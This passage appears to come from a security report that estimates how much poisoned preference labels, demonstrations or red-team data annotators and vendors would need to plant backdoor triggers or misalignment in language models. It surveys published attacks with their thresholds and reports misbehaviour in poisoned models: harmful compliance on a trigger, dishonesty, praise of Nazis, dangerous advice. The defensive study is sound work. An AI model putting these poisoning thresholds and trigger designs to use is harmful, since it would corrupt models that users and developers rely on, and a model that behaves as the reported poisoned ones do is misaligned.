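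An attacker who can't edit prompts can still use a word that users already type as the trigger for the behavior. Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions beginning with "How." Their model gave longer answers than a model trained on the correct labels on 70% of those questions and 54% of the others.

An ordinary annotator couldn't repeat this experiment. The researchers chose the best 5% of labels, about 16,500, from the entire dataset, while an annotator sees only the items in their own queue. The experiment better represents an attacker with access to the vendor's database.

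Making a model generally harmful takes many more flipped labels. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Flipping a carefully selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which leaves the labels with no information. A lone annotator on a large project could not flip even 25%.

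A later study by Wu and colleagues (2025) also assumed an attacker who controls only the labels. According to Kusaka and colleagues, the study found that preference training was vulnerable and that existing defenses gave limited protection.

### Adding a trigger to the prompt

Annotators who write red-team prompts, unlike those who only choose between responses, can include a trigger, a word or feature that switches on a planted behavior that otherwise stays hidden. Honest annotators don't use the trigger, so every comparison that contains it carries the attacker's label. The attacker's labels might make up 0.5% of the dataset, but no honest labels contradict them in those comparisons.

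Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured how much such an attacker could achieve. They tried to create a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request. They started with the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, where the person who wrote each prompt also judged the responses. In a random sample of these comparisons, they added "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and flipped the label. They then trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, and tested whether the reward models still scored the safer of two responses higher.

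| Share altered | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Altering 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut accuracy on inputs with the trigger from about 75% to 44%, averaged over the two models. (One passage in the paper misprints the share as 0.05%, which would be 21 comparisons.) A reward model that reversed all its judgments when the trigger was present would score about 25%, so altering 212 comparisons did roughly 60% of the possible damage. Nearly all of the possible damage required altering about ten times as many comparisons.

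The reward model's accuracy without the trigger barely changed even when Rando and Tramèr altered 10% of the data, so a developer who tested the model in the usual way would see nothing wrong. Six other triggers, one of them a single character, produced similar trends.

### Why reinforcement learning resists

A reward model that misjudges prompts with the trigger leads to a harmful product only if the main model trained with it also learns to respond to the trigger. Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned 7B reward models to train main models of both sizes, then compared the answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. At a 4% poisoning rate, the trigger failed to produce harmful answers. It began to work at 5% for both sizes and worked better at 10%.

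The attacker loses control in this second stage. While annotating, they could see a harmful response and mark it as better. In reinforcement learning, the main model writes the responses, so training can reinforce a harmful one only if the model produces it. Suppose it does so once in 1,000 prompts and training uses each prompt once. The 212 prompts with the trigger would then yield 0.2 harmful responses on average, and the 2,127 prompts in the 5% version would yield about two.

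The reward model's confidence also matters because training penalizes moving away from the starting model. If τ is 0.1 and a harmful response starts with a probability of one in 1,000, ideal training would raise that probability to 13% when the response leads by 0.5 in the reward model's score, and to 96% when it leads by 1. Rando and Tramèr found that more poisoned data made the reward model more confident in its wrong judgments. They argue that this confidence and the larger number of prompts with the trigger both help the behavior take hold. They also suggest that reinforcement learning tolerates false labels because it has to work despite frequent disagreement between honest annotators.

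Two variations lowered the threshold to 3%. The first ran reinforcement learning over the prompts twice, though the result was weaker than with 5% and a single pass. The main model was exposed to prompts with the trigger about 2,550 times, compared with 2,127 in the 5% version, so the poisoned share seems to matter more than the number of exposures. The second variation poisoned only conversations about murder, which worked well on that topic but spread poorly to others.

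The result also depends on where the reinforcement-learning prompts come from, which developers can check. Rando and Tramèr reused the annotators' prompts, as Anthropic had suggested in 2022. If a developer takes its prompts from elsewhere, the trigger may never appear in the main model's training, and the attack should be much harder.

### From shares to annotator hours

A security team needs to know how much labeling work these shares represent. Rando and Tramèr don't report how long labeling takes, so the next table assumes that an annotator takes five minutes to write a prompt and judge two responses.

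| Size of the dataset | 0.5%, enough to mislead the reward model | 5%, enough to change the main model |
|---|---|---|
| 42,537 comparisons | 212 comparisons, 18 hours | 2,127 comparisons, 177 hours |
| 1,000,000 comparisons | 5,000 comparisons, 417 hours | 50,000 comparisons, 4,167 hours |

For the dataset in the experiment, one person could mislead the reward model in a little over two working days and change the main model in about a month. With a million comparisons, changing the main model would take one person two years of full-time work, or 25 people about a month. The 16,500 flips in RankPoison would take 275 hours at one minute per item, a plausible pace for someone who only chooses between responses.

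The bottom row assumes that an attacker needs the same share of a larger dataset. The experiment with two passes gives some support for this, as does a theoretical result in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) about attackers who add comparisons of their own. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, summarize that result as showing that the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the original data. Nobody has confirmed this for triggers at the scale of a commercial project, so a careful developer should also consider the case where a fixed number is enough.

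Hours also have to be compared with how the vendor divides the work. About 20 crowdworkers produced most of Anthropic's early data, averaging about 4% each. If the harmlessness comparisons were that concentrated, one dishonest worker in this group could have misled the reward model by poisoning one in eight of their own comparisons, or 0.5% of the total. Poisoning almost all of them would have supplied nearly enough to change the main model, though a reviewer might have noticed.

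### Triggers under DPO

In DPO, the harmful text is already in the training pair, so the main model doesn't have to arrive at it in a second stage, and a trigger should need less data. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this on the same Anthropic dataset and concluded that 0.5% was enough, compared with at least 4% for the older method, although Rando and Tramèr themselves put the older figure at 5%.

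When Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the comparisons at random, as Rando and Tramèr mostly did, attacks on DPO also needed to poison 4 to 5% of them. They reached 0.5% by first training a model on the honest data and using it to find the comparisons whose reversal would have the most influence. Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection when poisoning reward models and gained little. DPO therefore seems to help attackers a lot if they can choose which comparisons to reverse, but little or not at all if they can't.

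Even the 0.5% figure depends on the number of training passes, the measure of harm and the model. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the trained Llama 2 7B's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the average was 3.42 with 0.5% selected comparisons and 3.43 with 4% random ones. After two passes, it was 2.09 with the selected comparisons and 2.45 with the random ones. When the researchers measured harm with a reward model trained on honest data, the selected 0.5% did less harm than the random 4% even after five passes. For Mistral 7B, the effect was much stronger at 1% than at 0.5%.

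The most influential comparisons differ from model to model. Those for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, and the top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma had 22% in common. An outsider who doesn't know which model the developer will train might therefore choose the wrong comparisons to poison. A lower τ made the poisoning more effective.

### Supplying whole comparisons

The strongest attackers in these experiments write the responses as well as label them. This is mainly a danger when a developer buys finished comparisons from a vendor or downloads a public dataset, because the developer then has no copy of its own to check the responses against.

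In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular company, product or group favorably or unfavorably. They chose six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They added 3,500 comparisons (1%) to a set of 349,000 from Reddit, and 2,000 (4.6%) to a set of 44,000 from Anthropic. They used Google's FLAN-T5 for both models, with 3 billion weights for the reward model and 11 billion for the main model.

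The poisoned reward models ranked honest pairs as accurately as before. But in 88% of Anthropic pairs and 90% of Reddit pairs, they scored a response that mentioned the target in the intended way higher than the response annotators had originally chosen. Reward models trained on honest data did so in 22% and 65% of pairs, respectively.

The researchers had the main model write 32 responses to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, and trained the model to imitate the kept responses. They did this three times. They counted an attack as successful if mentions of the target kept rising and reached at least 10% of test prompts, which happened in 18 of 24 cases. Unfavorable messages were harder to train into the model than favorable ones. In ten of the twelve cases with a favorable message, the model ended up mentioning the target in at least 95% of its answers, even where it was irrelevant.

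Again, the reward model could only choose among responses the main model wrote. If a model mentions the target in 5% of its responses, 81% of prompts will produce at least one mention in 32 responses. If it mentions the target once in 1,000 responses, that falls to 3%. Baumgärtner and colleagues had also poisoned the demonstrations used to prepare the main model, and every attack succeeded when the prepared model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its responses. They infer that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only for subjects a model already mentions fairly often.

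In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models with up to 32 billion weights, all trained with DPO. They altered 3% of Anthropic's comparisons by adding a common sentence to the prompt as a trigger and working a name or topic into the preferred response. They then measured how much more often the model mentioned that name or topic when the trigger was present. The increase, averaged over four names and topics, ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b.

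Larger models weren't reliably safer. The average increase was 31 points for the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen-2.5, 78 for the 14-billion version and 54 for the 32-billion version. For Llama 2, it was 67 points at 7 billion weights and 12 at 13 billion. The increase could also vary widely by subject within a single model. Llama 2 7B mentioned Trump 96 points more often and Tesla only 4 points more often, though the attacker had altered the same share of the data each time.

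*PoisonBench* also reports a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and the effect of the poisoning. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, each doubling of the share adds about the same amount, so the first fraction of a percent does disproportionate harm. Rando and Tramèr's reward models behaved roughly like this.

A more recent test shows that a model can learn a planted preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train a Pythia and a Qwen model, with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned to make the models hostile toward AI when AI was the subject. Both models learned to rate the attacker's response as more probable than the alternative on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but the hostility carried over only partly to the text they generated. Because DPO works on relative probabilities, a model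 can rate the hostile response as more probable than the alternative and still be more likely to write something else. Counting how many false labels a model has learned would therefore overstate the harm to users.

The next table lists the main results by what the attacker could change. "Selected" means the attacker searched the whole dataset for the most useful items.

| Attacker can change | Source | Models and training | Share altered | Result |
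|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, reinforcement learning | 5%, selected | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| Labels | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Mistral 7B, DPO | 25%, selected | As harmful as with 50% random flips |
| Prompts and labels | Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, reward model only | 0.5% | Accuracy with trigger falls from 75% to 44% |
| Prompts and labels | Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, reinforcement learning | 5% | Harmful answers with trigger |
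| Prompts and labels | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, DPO | 0.5% selected, or 4–5% random | Harmful answers with trigger |
| Whole comparisons | Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B, imitation of the best of 32 responses | 1% or 4.6%, plus demonstrations | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| Whole comparisons | Fu and colleagues | 22 models up to 32B, DPO | 3% | Mentions rise by 1 to 82 points |

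### How few flips could be enough

Experiments show that particular attacks work, but a cleverer attacker might need fewer flips. Kusaka and colleagues looked for the smallest number that would produce a given reward model. In their main analysis, as in the toy model of the warfarin question, training changes only the weights and not the features. The labels then affect the weights only through this sum:

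Σ θ_i × ( φ(x_i, y_i) − φ(x_i, z_i) )

Here φ is the list of features of a response, and θ_i is the probability that an annotator prefers y_i to z_i. The sum has one total for each feature. Two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model, so an attacker can replace a large set of flips with any smaller set that gives the same totals.

If length is the only feature, flipping one comparison whose responses differ by 100 words has the same effect as flipping ten whose responses differ by 10. A real reward model has thousands of features, and a smaller set of flips must match the original set's total for every one of them, which is possible only with many more comparisons than features. On artificial data, Kusaka and colleagues found that fewer flips were needed once comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one, and that the reduction grew with the size of the dataset.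 The number of flips needed could therefore be well below what a simple count would suggest.

On real data the reductions were smaller. Kusaka and colleagues started with the 5% of labels that RankPoison flips and looked for smaller sets of flips to replace them, using three models with 3,072 to 5,120 features. They cut the number of flips by 8 to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20 to 30% on one of about 161,000. On a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features, they found no reduction. The largest reduction, from 5% of labels to 3.5%, also weakened the attack, making the model's answers 27% longer instead of 55%.

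The theory assumes an unrealistically capable attacker who knows every comparison in the dataset, its honest label and how the reward model turns text into features. It also assumes that the attacker can set the probability of each label to any value, though a single annotator can only choose one response or the other, and that training finds the exact optimum. An annotator who sees only their own tasks can't make the calculations this attack requires, but an insider with the vendor's database and a model similar to the developer's might come close to the attacker in the theory. To account for such an insider, a developer could reasonably lower the thresholds from the experiments by a third.

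Yang and colleagues studied a similar problem for DPO, using a simplified model whose preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that flipping a given label shifts the slope of the training loss by the same amount and in the same direction, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker therefore has to find a set of flips whose shifts add up to the change they want.

This gives a developer a way to rule out some attacks. Let G be the size of the required change, B the largest shift that a single flip can cause, and μ a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the two most similar comparisons line up. No attack with K flips can hit the target exactly if

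G² > B² × (K + μ × K × (K − 1))

Suppose that G is 100 times B. If all comparisons pushed the model in the same direction, μ would be 1 and the attacker would need at least 100 flips. If they all pushed in unrelated directions, μ would be 0 and the minimum would be 10,000. With μ at 0.2, the minimum would be 222. Varied data is therefore harder to exploit than repetitive data. But μ depends on the two most similar comparisons, so a single pair of near-duplicates can bring it close to 1 and make the guarantee very weak. The developer must also specify the harmful model it is worried about before it can calculate G.

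The formula can show that an attack must fail, but an attack it doesn't rule out may still be impossible. Yang and colleagues' experiments don't show whether such attacks would work for realistic targets. They began with a known set of flips, calculated the model it would produce, and checked whether their methods could recover the set, so they knew a solution existed. On real data, they used at most 401 comparisons and looked for 7 or 10 flips.

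### What the experiments leave out

The researchers in these experiments edited finished public datasets rather than working as hostile annotators. That is much easier than deceiving reviewers for 177 hours, and they didn't have to get past hidden test questions or a second opinion. Rando and Tramèr say they assumed no checks for adversarial labels and that 5% may be impractical in real projects. Checks would presumably raise the share of false labels an attacker needs to submit, but none of these experiments shows by how much.

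Other differences could make an attack easier in practice. Rando and Tramèr used prompts and responses that Anthropic had collected for other models. A real attacker would see responses from the model under training, or one close to it, and could adapt the prompts to its weaknesses. Developers also collect data in several rounds, so an attacker could test a newer version of the model to see whether the earlier labels had worked.

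The models are small by current standards, with at most 13 billion weights in the reinforcement-learning experiments and 32 billion in the DPO experiments. Rando and Tramèr found that size made no difference, and Fu and colleagues found no consistent pattern, so neither result justifies adjusting damage estimates up or down for larger models.

Some current training uses no preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a program checks answers against fixed rules, an attacker has no outside labels to poison, and the paper calls this kind of training essentially robust to preference poisoning by construction. This doesn't protect against tampering by the people who write the rules or rubrics. A developer that combines several methods should apply this section's estimates only to the part of its training that uses human comparisons.

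A developer can get a better estimate from its own data. It can alter 0.5%, 1% and 5% of the comparisons in separate copies of a delivery, in the way a particular contractor could, and train a small model on each copy. Because results vary widely between models and subjects, the test should cover several planted behaviors and use a model from the same family as the product. It should measure both the reward model's accuracy and the answers users would see, since Rando and Tramèr's thresholds for the two differed by a factor of ten.

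## Estimating the damage from corrupted written examples and red-team data

In reinforcement learning, false preference labels can fail to corrupt the main model because it may never write the harmful text that they reward. An attacker who writes demonstrations doesn't have this problem. If they submit 200 harmful answers, the model trains on all 200 in every pass over the data.

Training on demonstrations means making this loss as small as possible:

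L(π) = − Σ log π( y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1) )

Here y_t is one token of a written response to the prompt x, and the sum runs over every token of every demonstration. If the model gives a token a probability of p, the push on that token's score is 1 − p. A token that the model chooses 90% of the time gets a push of 0.1, and one that it chooses once in 1,000 times gets 0.999. In the warfarin example, if the model already warns users, another demonstration that opens with a warning would barely change it, but one that opens with "Don't worry" would get almost the largest possible push.

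Annotators who also write the prompts can choose the topic and the trigger, which doesn't have to be an unusual word. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect as the trigger. They paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic responses and added them to 4,000 ordinary examples. When these pairs made up 1% of the data, or about 40 examples, a small Llama model's answers to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to standard English changed comparatively little. A reviewer can't search for a dialect as they could for "SUDO." Contractors who only answer assigned prompts have to use a trigger word or style that already occurs in those prompts.

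### How many poisoned demonstrations a trigger needs

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early estimate that corrupting a model takes about 100 poisoned examples. They trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten sets of examples, which mostly asked whether a text was positive or toxic. In five of the sets, they inserted negative texts that mentioned James Bond and labeled them positive. They then tested the models on 13 tasks absent from the training data. With enough poisoned examples, the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models misjudged nearly every negative text that mentioned James Bond but were as accurate as before on other texts.

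The attack could also work with correct labels. For this version, Wan and colleagues picked mildly positive texts that mentioned the name often and that a language model scored as negative. A reviewer who checked these examples one at a time would have had no reason to reject them.

The training data had only about 5,000 examples, so the 100 poisoned ones made up about 2%. A developer couldn't tell from the headline result whether an attacker needs a fixed 100 examples or 2% of the data, which would be 2,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000.

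Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to settle this by varying the amount of clean data. Their best-known result is about pretraining, the first phase of training. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted documents in the training text in which a trigger preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack failed with 100 documents.

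Souly and colleagues taught models to produce gibberish with 250 pretraining documents, but contractors who write demonstrations don't supply pretraining documents, and gibberish is probably easy to teach. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to plant a behavior for AI agents in a 4-billion-parameter model. After the later stages of training, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, but on at most 1.4% when the share was 0.01% or 0.0005%. If these shares refer to tokens, the smallest is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. The number of documents that is enough to teach gibberish may therefore not be enough for a more complicated behavior that also has to survive later training.

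The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are closer to a contractor's situation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful questions followed by a trigger and a harmful answer, mixed with refusals and ordinary conversations. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In a separate test, where the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more examples than Llama to learn harmful compliance.

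They also fitted a formula to the German results, with n for the size of the dataset and k for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

By this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about five more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so it's safer to rely on the trend than on exact values. The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of data. As the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

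If an annotator takes half an hour to write a demonstration, 50 to 90 examples would take 25 to 45 hours, or about a working week, even if the developer bought 100,000 demonstrations in all. More complicated behavior might take much longer, since *SilentCall* (2026) reports that a hidden agent behavior requires about 1,000 examples, again largely regardless of their share of the data.

### Whether the planted behavior would last

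A week of work is an uncomfortably low estimate, but it assumes conditions that favor the attacker. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on harmful compliance, half of the harmful questions in training always carried the trigger and a harmful answer, and the other half were paired with refusals. A developer would normally have far more refusals. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* covers a more realistic mixture, in which an attacker replaced 2% of the refusals with harmful answers and added a trigger to the prompts. The trigger still worked more than 90% of the time, even though honest refusals outnumbered the attacker's examples 49 to one.

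In the same paper, a later round of DPO on clean preference labels did deactivate the trigger. Souly and colleagues also weakened their triggers with further training. Training on 100 German questions with English answers cut the trigger's success rate to below 30% in the GPT-3.5 models that had learned to switch to German. When they placed the poisoned examples for harmful compliance at the start of fine-tuning, enough ordinary data afterward reduced the success rate almost to zero.

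The order in which a developer uses its data therefore matters a great deal, because later training may erase most of the effect of an attacker's demonstrations unless they are used in the final stage. Still, a developer shouldn't count on later training to remove a trigger. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on this inconclusive and cite a 2024 experiment in which planted behavior survived safety training, particularly in larger models.

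### Bad examples that spread to other behavior

Corrupted demonstrations can also do damage on subjects unrelated to their own. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests. The answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

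Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, some of them malicious, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. As evidence, they found that amplifying one internal feature associated with morally questionable characters made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and that suppressing it made the models trained on bad advice behave better.

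They also found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice, so the errors a reviewer is most likely to miss are at least as harmful as obvious ones. They produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning too, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A contracted expert who corrupts a scoring rubric might therefore cause the same kind of damage without writing any demonstrations.

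Real training data is mostly good, so researchers have tried to find out how much bad data it takes to damage a model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on mixtures of 6,000 examples and found misalignment when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), two of whom work for the data vendor Invisible Technologies, also tested mixtures. They call the effect of 10 to 25% incorrect data insignificant in their results section but call the effect of 10% dramatic in their conclusion, so the paper is little help in setting a threshold.

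These thresholds may be too reassuring, because they come from tests with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat and asked the same questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. They also mixed poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes and compared ordinary questions with versions that mentioned fishing or the sea.

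| Model and bad examples | Share of bad examples | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, poisonous fish recipes | 20% | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

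Some misalignment remained when the cue was present, even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture. The good data had mostly taught the models to limit their bad behavior to prompts with the cue. This complicates an encouraging result from OpenAI, where Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code and its misaligned answers nearly disappeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code, and their models still misbehaved when the prompt involved code.

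Good data can even activate bad examples that have little effect alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird and got a name that nobody has used since the 19th century. At most 10% of the model's answers to other questions from Michael then sounded like a 19th-century person. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users, 72% did. Their explanation is that the first dataset never separated Michael from the task of naming birds, so the model learned to associate the old-fashioned answers mainly with the task. The added examples showed that the task alone didn't call for such answers, so the model associated them with Michael instead.

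Imitating the 19th century is harmless, but Clarke and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind with examples of cheating on graded tasks. A developer who trains a test model only on one vendor's delivery could find nothing wrong, then create a trigger by mixing that delivery with honest data from other vendors. The developer should therefore train the test model on the full mixture, in the proportions planned for real training.

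### What a contractor with a small share could achieve

A contractor who writes 1% of the demonstrations probably can't cause the broad misalignment seen in OpenAI's experiments, which required a quarter of the data to be bad. The contractor could more realistically plant a trigger or cause misbehavior limited to one subject, because a few dozen to a few hundred examples may be enough. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) also reports that a model became dishonest when 1% of the examples in an ordinary fine-tuning task were misaligned. That is a lower share than in most of this research, and it would be unwise to base a security budget on this result alone.

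A vendor can do more damage if it supplies all the examples on a subject. Suppose health questions make up 5% of a developer's demonstrations and one firm writes them all. If its staff corrupted every answer, the model would learn bad health advice with nothing to contradict it. By analogy with the insecure code, it might also behave worse in general whenever health came up. A test with ordinary questions could still fail to reveal the problem.

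Investigators should be equally careful not to infer tampering from a few disturbing answers after fine-tuning. *Position* (2026) describes models that gave some misaligned answers after training on harmless data. When that data was a set of scatological preferences, 4.5% of coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another team's experiment with deliberately bad code.

### Firms that sell red-team data

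On April 4, 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked training documents for freelancers who produced red-team data for Scale AI, mainly through its Outlier platform. Best of AI's *Docs show how freelancers test AI by creating 'harmful' prompts* (2025), a short summary of the report, says that freelancers wrote prompts about subjects such as suicide, abuse and terrorism. The instructions encouraged them to be creative but set limits, particularly around child sexual abuse material. Freelancers could get wellness support but couldn't opt out of a risk category once assigned to it. According to Blum (2025), Scale began restricting access to its documents after Business Insider pointed out that they were public.

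The limit on child sexual abuse material is plainly right, but it means a developer has to protect its model on that subject another way. A customer who buys only the finished conversations may never see the other limits and assignments, which also determine what the model learns.

Vendors can unintentionally leave gaps in red-team data. *STAR* (2024) points out that red-teamers gravitate toward familiar or easy attacks, especially if they are paid for harms that are easy to identify, and that their attacks reflect their own experience. Pay can also encourage repetition. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), some crowdworkers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for some group starting with a given letter, which let them finish more tasks per hour. In the roughly 3% of the data tagged by subject, discrimination and hate speech were the most common, while self-harm,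 child abuse and terrorism were among the less common. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes that repeating the exercise may not widen its coverage if the team is assembled the same way, so ordering more conversations from the same people wouldn't necessarily help.

An omission can also be deliberate. Abbas and colleagues list withholding data as a form of insider attack. In their hypothetical example, a participant in a legal project holds back every document about one statute. The attacker adds nothing false, so there is no bad item for anyone to find.

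### A missing topic

Suppose a developer orders 10,000 red-team conversations about medicines, with corrected responses, and a project manager at the vendor leaves out parents' questions about children's doses. The manager might be hostile or might simply have no pediatrician available. Doctors working for the developer could read all 10,000 conversations and find nothing wrong with any label or correction.

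If a vendor leaves children's doses out of the training data, the trained model might give unsafe answers to 15% of questions about them, compared with 2% of questions on the subjects the data covers. If questions about children's doses make up 3% of all questions about medicines, the overall rate of unsafe answers would be 2.4% instead of 2%, which is easy to overlook. But if users ask a million questions about medicines a week, parents would get 4,500 unsafe answers about children's doses instead of 600. If the same vendor also wrote the developer's safety test and left out the same topic, the test would still show a rate of 2%.

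The developer could catch this by counting topics, if its own list of topics includes children's doses. It couldn't rely on the vendor's list, because whoever dropped the topic from the data could have dropped it from that list too. If a topic should make up 3% of the conversations, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 500 is about one in four million. *StepSafe* (2026) made a similar comparison for AI agents. It sorted unsafe examples into categories before and after adding 512 from red-teaming, and the share that were reporting faults rose almost eightfold, so the original data had contained few of them.

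Counting the conversations on each topic also doesn't show how useful they are for training. The manager could include 300 conversations about children's doses in which the user asks so crudely that any model would refuse. The topic would look covered, but the model would learn little about how to respond to a worried parent who misreads a label.

### Where the firm draws the line, and what it writes instead

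Red-team vendors also decide which responses count as harmful. Surge AI's guidance, for example, said that claims about AI taking over the world were unrelated to safety. Blum quotes a critic, Le Bonniec, who sees "techno-solutionist" thinking in the guidance. The rule makes sense for science fiction, which a chatbot shouldn't treat as dangerous. But Wang and colleagues at OpenAI count an intention to control humans as a sign of misalignment, so an annotator who applied Surge's rule literally might pass a response that these researchers would consider misaligned. A vendor's definition of harm can therefore hide evidence of the damage that corrupted data causes.

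Corrected responses are demonstrations, so everything above about written examples applies to them. Tampering is also harder to spot in them. A reviewer who finds instructions for a crime in a cooking dataset will be suspicious, but red-team data is supposed to contain harmful text, next to the response that should replace it. If someone or a faulty export script swapped the two fields in a few hundred records, the developer would train the model to imitate the harmful versions.

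### Testing only, or training as well

A firm that only tests a model can influence the developer's release decisions, but it can't poison the model in this way. If a dishonest tester hides a weakness, a second tester might find it.

The boundary between testing and training data is easy to cross. Scale AI says that it provides customers with "evaluation and alignment data," so a single firm can supply both the test and the training material. Anthropic's 2022 paper on its helpful and harmless assistant describes training on the comparisons that its red-teamers produced. A developer may also read a tester's report, write new examples based on the failures in it and train on those, so the tester can influence the training data without supplying any.

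If a developer trains a model on the red-team conversations that exposed a weakness and then tests it with them again, the model can pass without having improved on similar questions. An assessor should therefore ask whether any test conversation, or a rewritten version of one, has been used in training, and whether the firm that wrote it also supplied the data for the current test.

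## Vetting vendors and their workers

Most of the annotators known to have broken the rules wanted to be paid for less work, and hardly any have said they meant to damage a model. Vetting has to address both cheating and sabotage, because a saboteur can get in through the same unverified account or easy test as a cheat. A developer can check who owns a vendor, which firms it subcontracts to, who and where its workers are, and whether they have the skills for the job. It can also limit what the workers can access, set terms in the vendor's contract, and inspect the vendor's records and staff.

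### What annotators have done

The most common offense on OpenAI's projects appears to be using a chatbot to do the work. One contractor told Cox that it was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP." Another admitted to it and shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts forbid using language models on projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Cox's sources did not say how many contractors were removed, so the share of affected data is unknown.

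Contractors who use a chatbot to label data usually don't mean to harm the model, but they undermine the developer's other defenses. Majority voting, for example, corrects mistakes only when annotators make them independently. If three annotators paste the same comparison into the same chatbot, and it is right 84% of the time, their majority vote is also right only 84% of the time. Their agreement rate rises to nearly 100%, which makes their work look excellent.

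Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repeated words, heavy use of em dashes and suspiciously fast work. Under their instructions, they must judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They may not use AI-detection tools, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or any other AI tools, including Grammarly. They also may not tell a worker what made them suspicious, because the worker could then hide it better.

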